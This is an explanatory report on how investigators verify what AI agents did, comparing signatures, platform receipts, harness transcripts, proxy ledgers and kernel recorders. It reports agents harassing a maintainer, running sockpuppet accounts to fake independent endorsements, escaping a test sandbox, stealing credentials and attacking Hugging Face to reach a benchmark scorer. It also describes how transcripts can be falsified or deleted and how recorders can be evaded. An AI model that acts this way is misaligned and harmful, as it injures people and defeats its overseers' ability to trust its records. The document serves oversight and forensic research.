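A platform could also sign a receipt for each action it accepts. If GitHub signed the reply it sends when it accepts a comment, the harness could save that reply and anyone could check it with GitHub's public key. The method Kasselman and colleagues describe allows signed replies, but GitHub does not sign its ordinary replies this way.

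Mail services commonly sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, so a maintainer who kept the original notification email from GitHub may be able to prove to a stranger that GitHub's mail system sent those words. The maintainer should also save the public key, because mail services replace their keys. A forwarded message or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

A webhook message is weaker evidence for outsiders. GitHub can protect it with a code computed from a secret that GitHub and the project share. The project's server can use the code to check that the message came from GitHub, but outsiders can't rely on it, because the project could have used the secret to compute the code itself.

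Receipts would also leave gaps, because an agent could keep the receipt for a helpful comment and throw away the one for a threat. Numbering each account's receipts would reveal the omission, but the agent could still hide a threat posted from a second account, whose receipts would be numbered separately.

| Method | Who signs | What the signature identifies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Git commit signing | Holder of the account's key, or GitHub | Usually an account | In use |
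| AIVS session bundle | Agent or harness | A key | Individual draft |
| Sigstore | Holder of a short-lived key | A login, such as an email address | In use |
| SLSA provenance | Build service, from build level 2 | The source and the build process | In use |
| AIMS access token | Authorization server | The agent and, where there is one, the user | Working-group draft built on existing standards |
| Signed web request | Agent's service | The service that sent the request | In use at some companies |
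| Platform receipt | Receiving platform | The action it accepted and the account | Not general practice |

### The MJ Rathbun account

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a pull request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. The project required every new contribution to involve a human who understood the code. The agent then published an article accusing Shambaugh of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026), Shambaugh says the article mixed research into his life with invented details.

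The agent used the same name on GitHub and on its blog, so everyone could see which account was responsible, but nobody knew who ran the agent. It used OpenClaw, free software that people install on their own computers. Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code* quotes Shambaugh as writing that setting up such an agent required no proof of identity and that finding the computer it ran on was impossible in practice.

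Shambaugh found in GitHub's public data that the account had operated day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. Robert Lehmann, a reader who had worked out how to collect the account's activity, helped him. The Shamblog's forensic follow-up calls this timing good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It's strong evidence against one person typing everything, but the operator could still have ordered the attack with a single message. Shambaugh also looked for a pattern in the times of day, but much of the activity was replies to other people's comments, so it probably reflected when American users were awake.

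Shambaugh asked anyone claiming to be the operator to send him a unique code and then post the same code from one of the agent's accounts. Much like a signature, this would show that the person controlled the account when the code appeared, but not what they had told the agent the week before.

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. In the statement The Shamblog reproduces, the operator called the project a social experiment and denied ordering the attack or reading the article before publication. The operator recalled giving only brief instructions, including advice to "act more professional" once complaints arrived. One sentence of the denial reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", presumably with a "not" missing.

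The statement appeared on the agent's blog, so its author evidently had access to the blog. Shambaugh had no independent way to check the rest. He put the chance that the agent wrote the article without direction at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved it at 20 per cent, and that a human had posed as an AI at 5 per cent. These are one informed person's estimates, made without any record of communication between the operator and the agent.

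Such records may no longer exist in one place. The operator had switched between models from several providers, so no one company had seen everything. According to the agent's GitHub profile, as quoted in Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?*, the operator had deleted the machines the agent ran on, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable". Shambaugh asked GitHub to preserve the account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* describes the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

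If the agent had signed every post with a key on its own machine, readers could have confirmed that the same key had signed them all, but they could already largely tell from the accounts that the posts came from the same source. An AIMS-style token could have led GitHub or a court to the operator. The investigator would still have needed the operator's messages to learn whether the operator had ordered the attack.

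### Should agents have to identify themselves?

Shambaugh responded by calling for rules under which AI agents are identified and traced to their owners, and platforms have to enforce this. He also let the operator write to him anonymously, and later withheld clues about the operator's identity because he didn't want a witch hunt. A public register of agents and their owners would have taken that choice away from him.

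People have good reasons to use agents anonymously, such as researching an illness, contacting a support group or publishing evidence of corruption. If every request carried the same personal identifier, websites could compare their records and reconstruct much of a user's life. If the register linking identifiers to names were stolen, everyone in it would be exposed. Sigstore's public log already has a milder version of this problem, because a signer's email address can stay there permanently.

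One reply is that platforms could recognise an agent without learning who owns it. Each platform could see a different stable pseudonym, while an identity provider kept the owner's name and disclosed it only under a court order. Kasselman and colleagues similarly recommend that tokens reveal as little personal information as possible and work only at the service they are meant for. Where more privacy is needed, they prefer tokens that can't be read without the authorization server. These measures protect people from casual tracking, but people still have to trust the provider, and a government that wants to find a dissident may easily get a court order.

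Enforcement is harder to reconcile with privacy. An agent that ignores the rules can open an ordinary account and claim to be a person. To catch it, a platform would have to ask all users to prove they are human, including people who have never used an agent. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let people prove this without revealing who they are, but somebody has to issue the credentials, and a person can lend one to an agent.

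Compulsory identification is easiest to justify for actions that could harm many people and that few people need to perform anonymously. Requiring a known key to publish a release of matplotlib would protect the users behind its roughly 130 million monthly downloads and affect only a few maintainers. The same requirement for every comment would reduce privacy far more, and a dishonest agent could still comment through a person's account.

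### Signatures against the four access levels

At level 1, an agent can delete its own posts but can't withdraw a signature that someone else has saved. If it force-pushes a cleaned-up branch, a saved copy of the old commit still shows which key signed the malicious version. This doesn't help with GitHub comments, which carry no signature from their author.

Extra accounts weaken signatures considerably, because an agent at level 2 can create a separate key for each one. The fake reviewer in the AISI case could have signed her endorsement, and it would have passed every check. A project can guard against this by accepting approvals only from keys it listed beforehand, as in-toto allows. But an agent that administers the repository can remove GitHub's requirement for signed commits.

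An agent at level 3 can sign anything. Keeping the key in a protected chip stops the agent from copying it, but an agent that can run commands may still be able to use the chip to sign. Hiding the key from the language model has the same limit. Short-lived certificates are more useful because they restrict what the agent can sign after the firm shuts it out, and trusted timestamps stop it from backdating new signatures. A build service at SLSA's build level 3 keeps its key out of the agent's reach, so the agent can't forge the service's record of a build.

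At level 4, an agent with help from the signer's identity provider could obtain a valid certificate in another person's name. With Sigstore, that person could find the false certificate in the public log, but only if they were looking for it. A dishonest platform could also sign a receipt for a comment the agent never sent. To dispute the receipt, the firm would need its own transcript or the model provider's stored calls.

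## Can the agent's own transcript be believed?

The firm in the earlier example would need its agent's transcript to dispute a false receipt, because the transcript is meant to cover everything the agent did on any platform. It's also usually the only record of the agent's plans, its failed attempts and the order in which it tried things. GitHub has no record of a test that failed on the agent's machine, or of a comment the agent drafted and abandoned. In the AISI case, the transcript showed that one agent ran both accounts and had timed the second account's endorsement to look independent.

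Dai and colleagues measured how much a transcript helps by asking AI models to identify the original fault in each of 140 runs in which agents repaired faulty code. The best model identified the fault in 17% of the runs it answered when given only the final code, and in 91% when given only the transcript.

A transcript may lack the model's reasoning, though. For its Claude 4 models, Anthropic returns a summary of the reasoning. According to AWS's *Thinking encryption*, the full reasoning comes back encrypted in a "signature" field, which the API uses to verify that Claude produced it. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in logs saved by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and finding a 600-character signature with no text. Anthropic holds the key, so an investigator with such a log can see what the model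 asked to do but would need Anthropic's help to read its reasoning.

### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

In all sixteen frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, only the harness writes the transcript. None of them keeps a record that an outsider could verify without trusting the harness. Three kept a log that the harness only added to, and one of these had a checksum, which the harness computed itself. A model made these judgements from the source code and had to quote a file and line for each. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen frameworks and gave partial credit to the sixteenth, aider. Human reviewers then ruled that aider keeps no such record, but the study's human checks didn't cover the other fifteen.

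The audit left out Claude Code because its source isn't public. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar arrangement, in which Claude Code saves transcripts as unencrypted text files on the user's machine, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and deletes them after 30 days by default. Sending the record elsewhere doesn't necessarily add a second writer either. *Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that commercial tracing services such as Langfuse and LangSmith collect their data from inside the agent's process, and that an operator could rewrite the data before the agent's owner sees it.

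A hash chain can't reveal that a record was already false when it was hashed. Dai and colleagues had aider write 28 false records, and all of them passed their hash-chain checks because the harness hashed them exactly as it would have hashed true ones. Half lacked the model's first reply, and the other half ended with an invented claim that the model had rerun "the whole suite; every test passes". Zhao and colleagues cite the result to support their formal argument that a verified log need not be complete.

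Dai and colleagues examined 365 unaltered transcripts from five harnesses and found 33 that would mislead a reader, 31 of them from SWE-agent. When SWE-agent ran with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 19 of 28 transcripts lacked at least one tool call, and 37 of the 412 calls the model sent were missing altogether. These omissions were unintended. In 21 cases the model had sent several calls at once, and in 14 it had included a time limit that SWE-agent doesn't accept. With Claude Sonnet 5, only four of SWE-agent's 28 transcripts were misleading, so the reliability of a harness's transcripts may depend on the model.

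### How well readers spot an altered transcript

To test whether a careful reader would notice tampering, Dai and colleagues copied 115 transcripts and made one change to each copy. They removed an entry, reworded one (for example, turning a failed test into a passed one), or added one describing something that never happened. They kept repairing telltale formatting errors until a model that saw both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

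Three models then judged each copy without seeing its counterpart. So did twenty people, with three judging each copy and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Clean copies flagged in error | Removed entries detected | Added entries detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% | 39% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% | 22% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% | 83% | 93% |
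| People | 37% | 10% | 35% | 46% |

Gemini's 85% detection rate comes with many false alarms. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 transcripts were false, Gemini would flag about 85 of them, along with 375 honest ones. Sonnet would flag 49 false ones and 47 honest ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. DeepSeek flagged transcripts with removed entries barely more often than clean ones, so it was little help in detecting removals.

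The aider records gave similar results when the researchers asked two of the models directly whether each record was faithful. Sonnet doubted seven of the 14 records with a missing reply, but also five of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted eight of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 honest ones. Both doubted the invented test report more often than the missing reply, Sonnet all 14 times and DeepSeek 11 times. But when asked only what had happened in the run, Sonnet quoted the invented report as the agent's own words every time.

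The models also overestimated their evidence. They labelled 87% to 96% of their cited passages as having support beyond the agent's own words. Under the study's fixed rules, only 41% to 69% had such support, even though the rules were lenient enough to count tool output that the harness itself had saved. Only 16% to 22% of the citations pointed to material that the harness hadn't written.

### How a second writer works

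A harness has to contact the model to find out what to do next, and it has to start programs or change files to do it. Dai and colleagues recorded both kinds of activity from outside the harness:

1. All traffic with the model passes through a proxy, an intermediary program that saves every request and reply.
2. A recorder on the agent's machine logs every program that starts and every file that changes.
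3. Both sets of entries go into a separate ledger, which has a hash chain and outside timestamps.
4. Another small program copies the transcript while the harness is writing it, so that a later edit won't match the copy.

After the run, a checking program splits the transcript into units. Each unit is one piece of model text, the contents of one tool call, or one tool output. The program searches the transcript for every unit in the proxy's ledger and reports any that are missing as omissions. It then searches the ledger for every unit in the transcript. If a unit isn't there, the harness invented or reworded it.

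Here is how that might look for the agent that ran only half its tests. The entries are invented.

| Ledger | Transcript | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The model asks to run the first half of the tests | The same request | Match |
| The harness returns "12 tests passed" | The same output | Match |
| The model writes "I still need to run the rest" | Nothing | Omission |
| Nothing | The model writes "I ran the rest and they passed" | Fabrication |

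If the harness had replaced the first sentence with the second, both findings would come from one rewrite.

Honest transcripts can also differ from the ledger. For example, the last tool output of a run often isn't sent back to the model, so the proxy doesn't see it. The checking program therefore allows a short list of exceptions, based on an entry's position and type. It ignores wording because a dishonest harness could copy any wording that the rules allowed.

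The proxy delayed each model call by about one millisecond. The ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the transcripts, mainly because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the ledger keeps each version.

### Tests of the second writer

The checks found all 28 of aider's false records, but the researchers knew in advance what was wrong with those. In a harder test, the checking program read 115 altered transcripts from runs driven by DeepSeek V4 Pro, one at a time and without seeing the originals. It found 109 of the alterations: 43 of 44 omissions, all 28 rewrites and 38 of 43 fabrications.

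The false alarms in that test are harder to interpret because Dai and colleagues added exceptions after seeing them. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 clean transcripts with only the exceptions they had named beforehand, and one after they added the others. They therefore settled every rule and exception before running three of the harnesses with GPT-5.5. This time the program found 64 of 66 alterations, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 clean transcripts. The check for omissions flagged 15 of those 84, all of them SWE-agent transcripts that really did lack tool calls.

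To check that a very loose rule didn't explain the lack of false alarms, the researchers compared 199 clean transcripts with ledgers from different runs. The program flagged every one.

They then gave DeepSeek the rules and the ledger entries and asked it to add an undetectable falsehood to each of 100 transcripts. All 65 attempts that used new wording failed. The other 35 reused a genuine sentence and succeeded, because the program checked only whether the sentence had ever appeared. A harness could exploit this by repeating "The tests passed", written about the first half of the tests, after the second half. A one-line fix made halfway through the experiment caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also wrongly flagged two of 21 clean transcripts from one harness.

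A harness can also corrupt the proxy's record by giving the model false results. In 14 runs, Dai and colleagues made a harness change any failure of the key test to a pass before the result reached the model or the transcript. The ledger's copy of the model traffic then contained the same false result. But the recorder on the machine had logged the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded. This exposed the change in all 11 runs where the test failed, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

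Giving the whole ledger to a reader was less effective. In two of those runs, the fault was still there at the end. Sonnet detected this from the transcript alone, but reported the fault as fixed when it was also given the ledger. The ledger is most useful when a program compares it with the transcript.

These are strong results for a narrow setting. The study covered five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, all with an honest operator. Its runs lasted at most seven minutes, whereas the worst run in the AISI case lasted 34.5 hours. The test with GPT-5.5 also blocked every network connection except the one through the proxy, and an agent that posts on GitHub couldn't work under that restriction. Each additional route out would also need a recorder.

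### Copies kept by the model provider

An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it to match a false transcript. The model provider's copies of the model calls are a check on this. Dai and colleagues retrieved these copies for all 708 calls from the 84 runs and found that they matched the ledger byte for byte. When they later added two harnesses that receive streamed replies, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls, so more than a quarter could not be checked against an outside copy.

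Those researchers collected their copies within 24 hours, but an investigator who comes later may find nothing. OpenAI's rules set a default storage period of 30 days for responses from its Responses API, one of the main ways programs call its models. The harness writes each request, including the setting that controls storage, so a harness designed to deceive could turn storage off. OpenAI's *Delete chat completion* describes a command that deletes a stored exchange from another of its APIs. An agent that obtained a suitable key could use this command to delete the copy that contradicts its transcript.

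OpenAI also keeps abuse-detection logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses. Approved customers can have that content excluded under Zero Data Retention. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a similar 30-day limit for its API, with exceptions for legal duties, policy enforcement and special agreements.

Companies have good reasons to want less of their data stored, since prompts can contain trade secrets or medical records. Anthropic required data from its most capable models to be kept for at least 30 days. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic began backing away from this requirement in September after business customers objected. One of OpenAI's newer arrangements combines Zero Data Retention with automated safety monitoring and requires storage that the customer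 controls. That may be better for privacy, but evidence in the customer's own storage is a weaker check on a dishonest customer.

Providers also hold some transcripts for much longer. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, its Compliance API stores transcripts from Claude Code sessions on users' machines for six years by default, except where Zero Data Retention applies. Anthropic keeps transcripts of the agents it hosts until the customer deletes them. Comparing a Claude Code transcript with the stored copy would reveal a change made after Anthropic received the copy, but not an entry that was false from the start, because the harness wrote both.

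### When the model can alter its own transcript

In the experiments by Dai and colleagues, the harness falsified the record without the model's involvement. A model normally can't edit its transcript, because it can only send requests to the harness. But it can edit the transcript if it can run commands under the user account that owns the file. If the file is plain text, like Claude Code's, one command is enough to reword an entry.

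The harness would normally record that command too, so the model would also have to hide it. The model could leave a script that cleans the file after the session ends. It could also change how the harness keeps records. Anthropic documents a setting that stops Claude Code from saving transcripts, a retention period that users can reduce to one day, and a command that deletes a project's transcripts, with an option to skip the confirmation. These are reasonable privacy features, but a model with enough access could misuse them. Altered transcripts were a problem for investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

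A second writer still helps here, because the proxy saves the model's request before the harness carries out the command. But the model must not be able to reach the ledger. In the first runs by Dai and colleagues, the harness inherited a database login that would have let it add entries in the outside recorder's name. A model that could read the harness's settings might have found and used that login. None of the harnesses added such entries, and the researchers used separate logins for later runs.

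The ledger also can't correct false statements in the model's output. If the model outputs "All tests pass" after running half of them, the transcript and the ledger both contain that sentence, so they match. To find the false claim, an investigator has to compare it with the list of programs that ran.

### Recorders in the operating system

That list can come from the kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs have to go through the kernel to open files, start other programs or use the network. A Linux feature called eBPF lets an administrator attach small monitoring programs at these points without changing the agent or its harness.

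*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to match a model's messages with what happened on the machine. It reads each message to the model just before encryption and each reply just after decryption. It links an action to a reply if the agent's own process tree carried it out, if it followed within a fraction of a second, or if it used a file name or address from the reply. In one test, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden command to send out the machine's list of user accounts. The tool traced the attack from the page visit to the outgoing connection and condensed 521 events into 37. It slowed three coding tasks by an average of 2.9%.

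This tool would miss a delayed script. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that schedules a malicious script to run every hour and then exits. The system's scheduler starts the script, so it runs outside the agent's process tree and long after the model's reply. The paper's own tool labels each exchange with the model and attaches that label to any file the agent writes as a result. A program that later opens the file picks up the label. In the paper's test, this traced the script's network connection back to the exchange that had produced the script. The same method could in principle trace a script that a model left behind to clean its transcript.

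Bao and colleagues' recorder added at most 8% to running time, but the only evidence for its accuracy is two case studies. They haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated programs or fail to reach the right ones. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a narrower recorder that follows programs and ordinary files but not the model's messages. Cui, Gu and colleagues treat the harness as untrusted and assume that the agent hasn't gained control of the kernel. An agent with full administrative rights may be able to switch such a recorder off.

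Recording from outside the harness can also miss actions inside it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) first intercepted shell commands, but found that this missed the agents' built-in tools for reading and editing files. It then added the agent's own event stream and hashes of every file before and after the run. The event stream depends on the harness again. The file hashes don't, but they can't show a file that the agent created and deleted during the run.

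Zhang notes that kernel recording tools don't make their output tamper-evident, so an operator would still have to add a hash chain and send checkpoints elsewhere.

### What an outside recorder sees of a GitHub comment

It is harder to determine how much of this evidence remains once an action leaves the machine. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) avoids the problem by giving its agents simulated services, which the testers control and can record directly. On the real GitHub, how much remains depends on where the recorder runs. Suppose the agent posts "All tests pass" at 14:02.

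| Recorder | What it can record of the comment |
|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues' kernel recorder | Any program the agent started and the files it used, but not the connection |
| Bao and colleagues' kernel recorder | The model's request to post, and a connection to GitHub |
| Proxy between harness and model | The model's request to post, and GitHub's reply as the harness passed it on |
| Proxy between the agent and the internet | The web address and the text sent to GitHub |

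*AgentBouncer*, a security tool for coding agents, includes a proxy of the last kind. It decrypts web requests to obtain their type, address and content, but for other connections the tool's automated judge receives only the destination and port number (*AgentBouncer*, 2026). If an agent pushed code to GitHub over SSH, an encrypted connection that isn't a web request, the proxy would show little more than that the agent had contacted GitHub. The agent in the AISI case used Tor, so a recorder that logged only destinations might have shown a Tor relay and not GitHub.

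*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reviews studies that used patterns in encrypted traffic to work out which agent was running or what a conversation was about. These patterns could support other evidence of who acted, but they can't establish the wording of a comment. According to the same paper, a recorder on the user's computer can't capture agents that run entirely in the cloud. An agent could therefore avoid the recorder by renting a server and continuing its work there.

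The proxy between harness and model will also record a false reply in the ledger if the harness reports that GitHub accepted the comment when GitHub refused it. The exit code that exposed the false test results may not help here, because a harness can contact GitHub without starting a separate program, in which case there is no exit code to check.

A notary could confirm GitHub's reply without GitHub having to sign it. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a method in which an independent notary takes part in the encrypted connection without learning what it contains. The agent's side can later prove that a specific exchange with a specific server took place, and choose which parts to reveal. The paper calls the method complete, meaning that anyone can produce a proof for any genuine exchange. The resulting record can still be incomplete, because the agent could prove that it posted a helpful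 comment and never mention that it also posted a threat.

The most reliable approach is to match the recorder's records against the platform's. The recorder shows the request leaving the machine at 14:02, and GitHub's record shows the same words arriving from a particular account. An investigator who finds a comment on GitHub with no matching request should suspect that the agent used an unmonitored route or that someone else used the account.

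### Transcripts at each access level

| Level | Transcript alone | With a second writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Its own posts | The agent can't change it, but the harness may have left things out | The comparison exposes most omissions and false entries |
| 2. Several accounts | Can show that one run used both accounts | Confirms that the model asked to post from both |
| 3. The machine and keys | The agent can rewrite it or stop it | The ledger is safe if it is on another machine, but may miss later actions |
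| 4. The keeper of the outside record | The agent can rewrite it if it also controls the machine | The ledger can be false too, leaving the provider's copies |

At the first two levels, the transcript is usually the best guide to what the agent was trying to do. When several runs share one account, as some of AISI's did, investigators need each run's transcript.

At level 3, an investigator shouldn't rely on the transcript alone. An agent whose model runs on a provider's computers can't easily avoid a proxy on a separate machine, because it needs a new model call for each decision. But a script the agent has already written can keep running without the model, and an agent with open internet access could send its questions to a different model. For those actions, the investigator has to turn to network records and GitHub.

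At level 4, the provider's copies help only if the provider is independent of whoever controls the ledger. When a company such as OpenAI runs its own models as agents, it is both operator and provider. An outsider then has only one organisation's account of the run, however many copies the company keeps, and has to check that account against records from the platforms where the agent acted.

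## How was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face reconstructed?

OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face and built their models, so its records alone could not have settled what the agents did. Hugging Face published a reconstruction from its own records on 27 July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the same events from OpenAI's side after six days on its premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

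OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat got out of their isolated test environment through Artifactory, the server that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 of them also used Artifactory as an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for test solutions or clues about the scoring. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and copied private data between 11 and 13 July.

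### What Hugging Face recovered

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous system of agents was responsible but not which model powered it. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had already used AI models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. Safety filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company.

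Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), eleven days later. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), reports about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters. The actions run from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

Hugging Face reconstructed these actions from logs on a machine that belonged to neither company. The agents had launched the attack from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running code, which they took over after a customer of the cloud provider Modal left it open to the internet. While shutting the agents out, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from this sandbox and matched them with its own platform logs. The agents had split up and encrypted many of the programs they sent, but Hugging Face decoded most of them with help from GLM-5.2.

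An action that appears in both sets of logs is well established, because the agents didn't write Hugging Face's logs. One that appears only in the sandbox's logs is less certain, because the agents had full control of the sandbox and could have edited its logs. Hugging Face recovered only part of the sandbox's logs, so the total is a minimum.

### How OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible

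On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI had not yet linked the attack to its own tests.

Two days later a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems, and its staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI asked Hugging Face for help revoking the credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. According to Willison's (2026) summary of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised at this point that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

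In its more careful written account, OpenAI says that Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, which pointed to a possible connection. Hugging Face then reported that its investigation had found both the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 storage account. These two matches are stronger evidence than the credentials, because several of the credentials the agents used had been exposed on the public internet, where an unrelated attacker could also have found them. An unrelated attacker would be much less likely to have left traces of both OpenAI's server and that storage account.

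Neither company could have made the match alone, because Hugging Face had the traces but no transcripts, and OpenAI had not searched its transcripts for this attack. The companies could have compared records on 17 July if either had known what to ask about. A victim could make such comparisons easier by sharing hashes of stolen credentials. Other companies could then search their own records for a match without anyone circulating credentials that still work.

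OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June an alert led its responders to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. On-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. In early July heavy traffic from agents knocked Artifactory out, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI replaced the server and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board at the time. It estimates that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

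### The transcripts and the message board

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. The transcripts contained the models' raw reasoning, whereas AISI had received only summaries for its own incident. Agents posted messages on the board by creating folders whose names contained the text. OpenAI's copy held about 20 million files and folders, of which 1.2 million had the prefix that agents used for messages.

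Most of those 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that the agents had split across hundreds or thousands of entries each. The team identified 5,855 of these files and could decode 4,489. It also found about 63,000 separate messages. The team and an OpenAI researcher examined the 18.8 million entries without the prefix and concluded that they did not look like deliberate communication.

| | Hugging Face's reconstruction | Wijk and colleagues |
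|---|---|---|
| Main records | Agents' logs from the outside sandbox, Hugging Face's platform logs | Transcripts and message board from OpenAI |
| Period | 9 to 13 July | Mainly 7 to 13 July |
| Best evidence of | What the agents did to Hugging Face's systems | Who did what, and why |
| Main gaps | The agents' reasoning, logs it could not retrieve | Lost stretches of transcripts, events after 13 July |

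The transcripts show that Hugging Face's explanation of the agents' motives was incomplete. Hugging Face had inferred that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts. When it had to pick one main motive, it picked the scorer for about 60% of the agents and the solutions or records for about 30%. These percentages are rough, because the team did not have time to check the labels closely and warns that the two motives are hard to separate.

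The transcripts and the board show hundreds of agents dividing the work among themselves, with a few handing out assignments. Hugging Face's summary refers to "the agent", in the singular, because many of the commands reached the company through the same outside sandbox.

### How much of the record was missing

OpenAI first gave Wijk and colleagues about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, all chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how complete this set was, the team took random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could match only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the board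 and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had.

The team repeated its test on the larger set with 100 random messages, excluding files, posted between 7 and 13 July. An AI analyst searched the transcripts for the exact tool call that had posted each message and found it for 93 of them. It identified a likely author for six of the other seven.

The reasons for these near misses differ. Three messages appeared after their author's transcript had ended, in one case about three and a half hours later. Two came from an agent whose environment had been reset, which erased that stretch of its transcript. That agent later saw the messages on the board and reasoned that it did not remember sending them. The remaining cases involved an automated script and a tool call that the analyst simply could not find. (The published breakdown adds up to 101 messages, so one of its counts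 must be wrong.)

From this test the team drew two estimates:

- The agents in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages.
- The transcripts show a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The second figure is lower because a transcript can be in the dataset but have pieces missing. A separate calculation suggested that resets had erased 3% to 4% of the agents' activity, which is consistent with this explanation. Both figures are somewhat uncertain because the sample was only 100. By a standard calculation, 93 successes are compatible with a true figure between about 86% and 97%, and 99 successes are compatible with a true figure as low as just under 95%.

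The test measures only coverage of the board. An agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the board would have posted no messages to trace, so the test could not show whether its transcript was missing. Agents also exchanged files through other services and other parts of Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that at least 95% of the unauthorised communication through Artifactory went through this board. The team had a similar impression but did not check the figure carefully.

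The larger dataset let the team correct a mistake. When it had only the smaller one, the team thought the word PHASEONE on the board referred to a stage of some project. It was actually part of the names of two agents, one that had started the board and another that assigned work to hundreds of agents. The team also discovered only on its last visit that some transcripts contained falsified tool calls.

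### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. To put events in order, Wijk and colleagues searched for places where an agent happened to learn the time, for example by checking its computer's clock. They then spaced the actions in between evenly over time. If one result showed 14:00 and another, 20 steps later, showed 14:10, they would assign 14:05 to the step halfway between them.

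They tested this by hiding known times and estimating them from their neighbours. Across about 139,000 such cases, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. These results overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence about long stretches without any.

All of those times came from the transcripts, so the team also asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions. The transcripts showed times for ten of the actions, and these were accurate to within seconds. The other ten times were estimates, accurate to within a few minutes. This is accurate enough to tell which day an agent joined the attack, but not always which of two agents discovered something first. In one case the method seemed to place an agent's tampering before the board existed, and the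 team concluded that the date, the order of the transcript or the finding itself was probably wrong.

OpenAI's published timeline puts the first leak of files from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 on 11 July and the first command run on one at 16:07 that day. The team puts them at about 04:40 and about 16:00. The two accounts are not fully independent, because OpenAI's report drew partly on the team's findings and the team took some technical details from OpenAI and Hugging Face.

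The accounts also differ in places. OpenAI dates the first message on the board to 16:01 on 8 July, while the team dates it to about 23:00. According to the team, the agent that started the board had created test folders about seven hours before it wrote to anyone, so OpenAI may have counted one of those as the first message. The accounts agree that an agent posted Hugging Face credentials to the board at about 09:40 on 10 July, but OpenAI counts 14 valid ones and the team mentions two. An investigator would have to check the original message to establish exactly what the agents had obtained.

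### Names and signatures on the board

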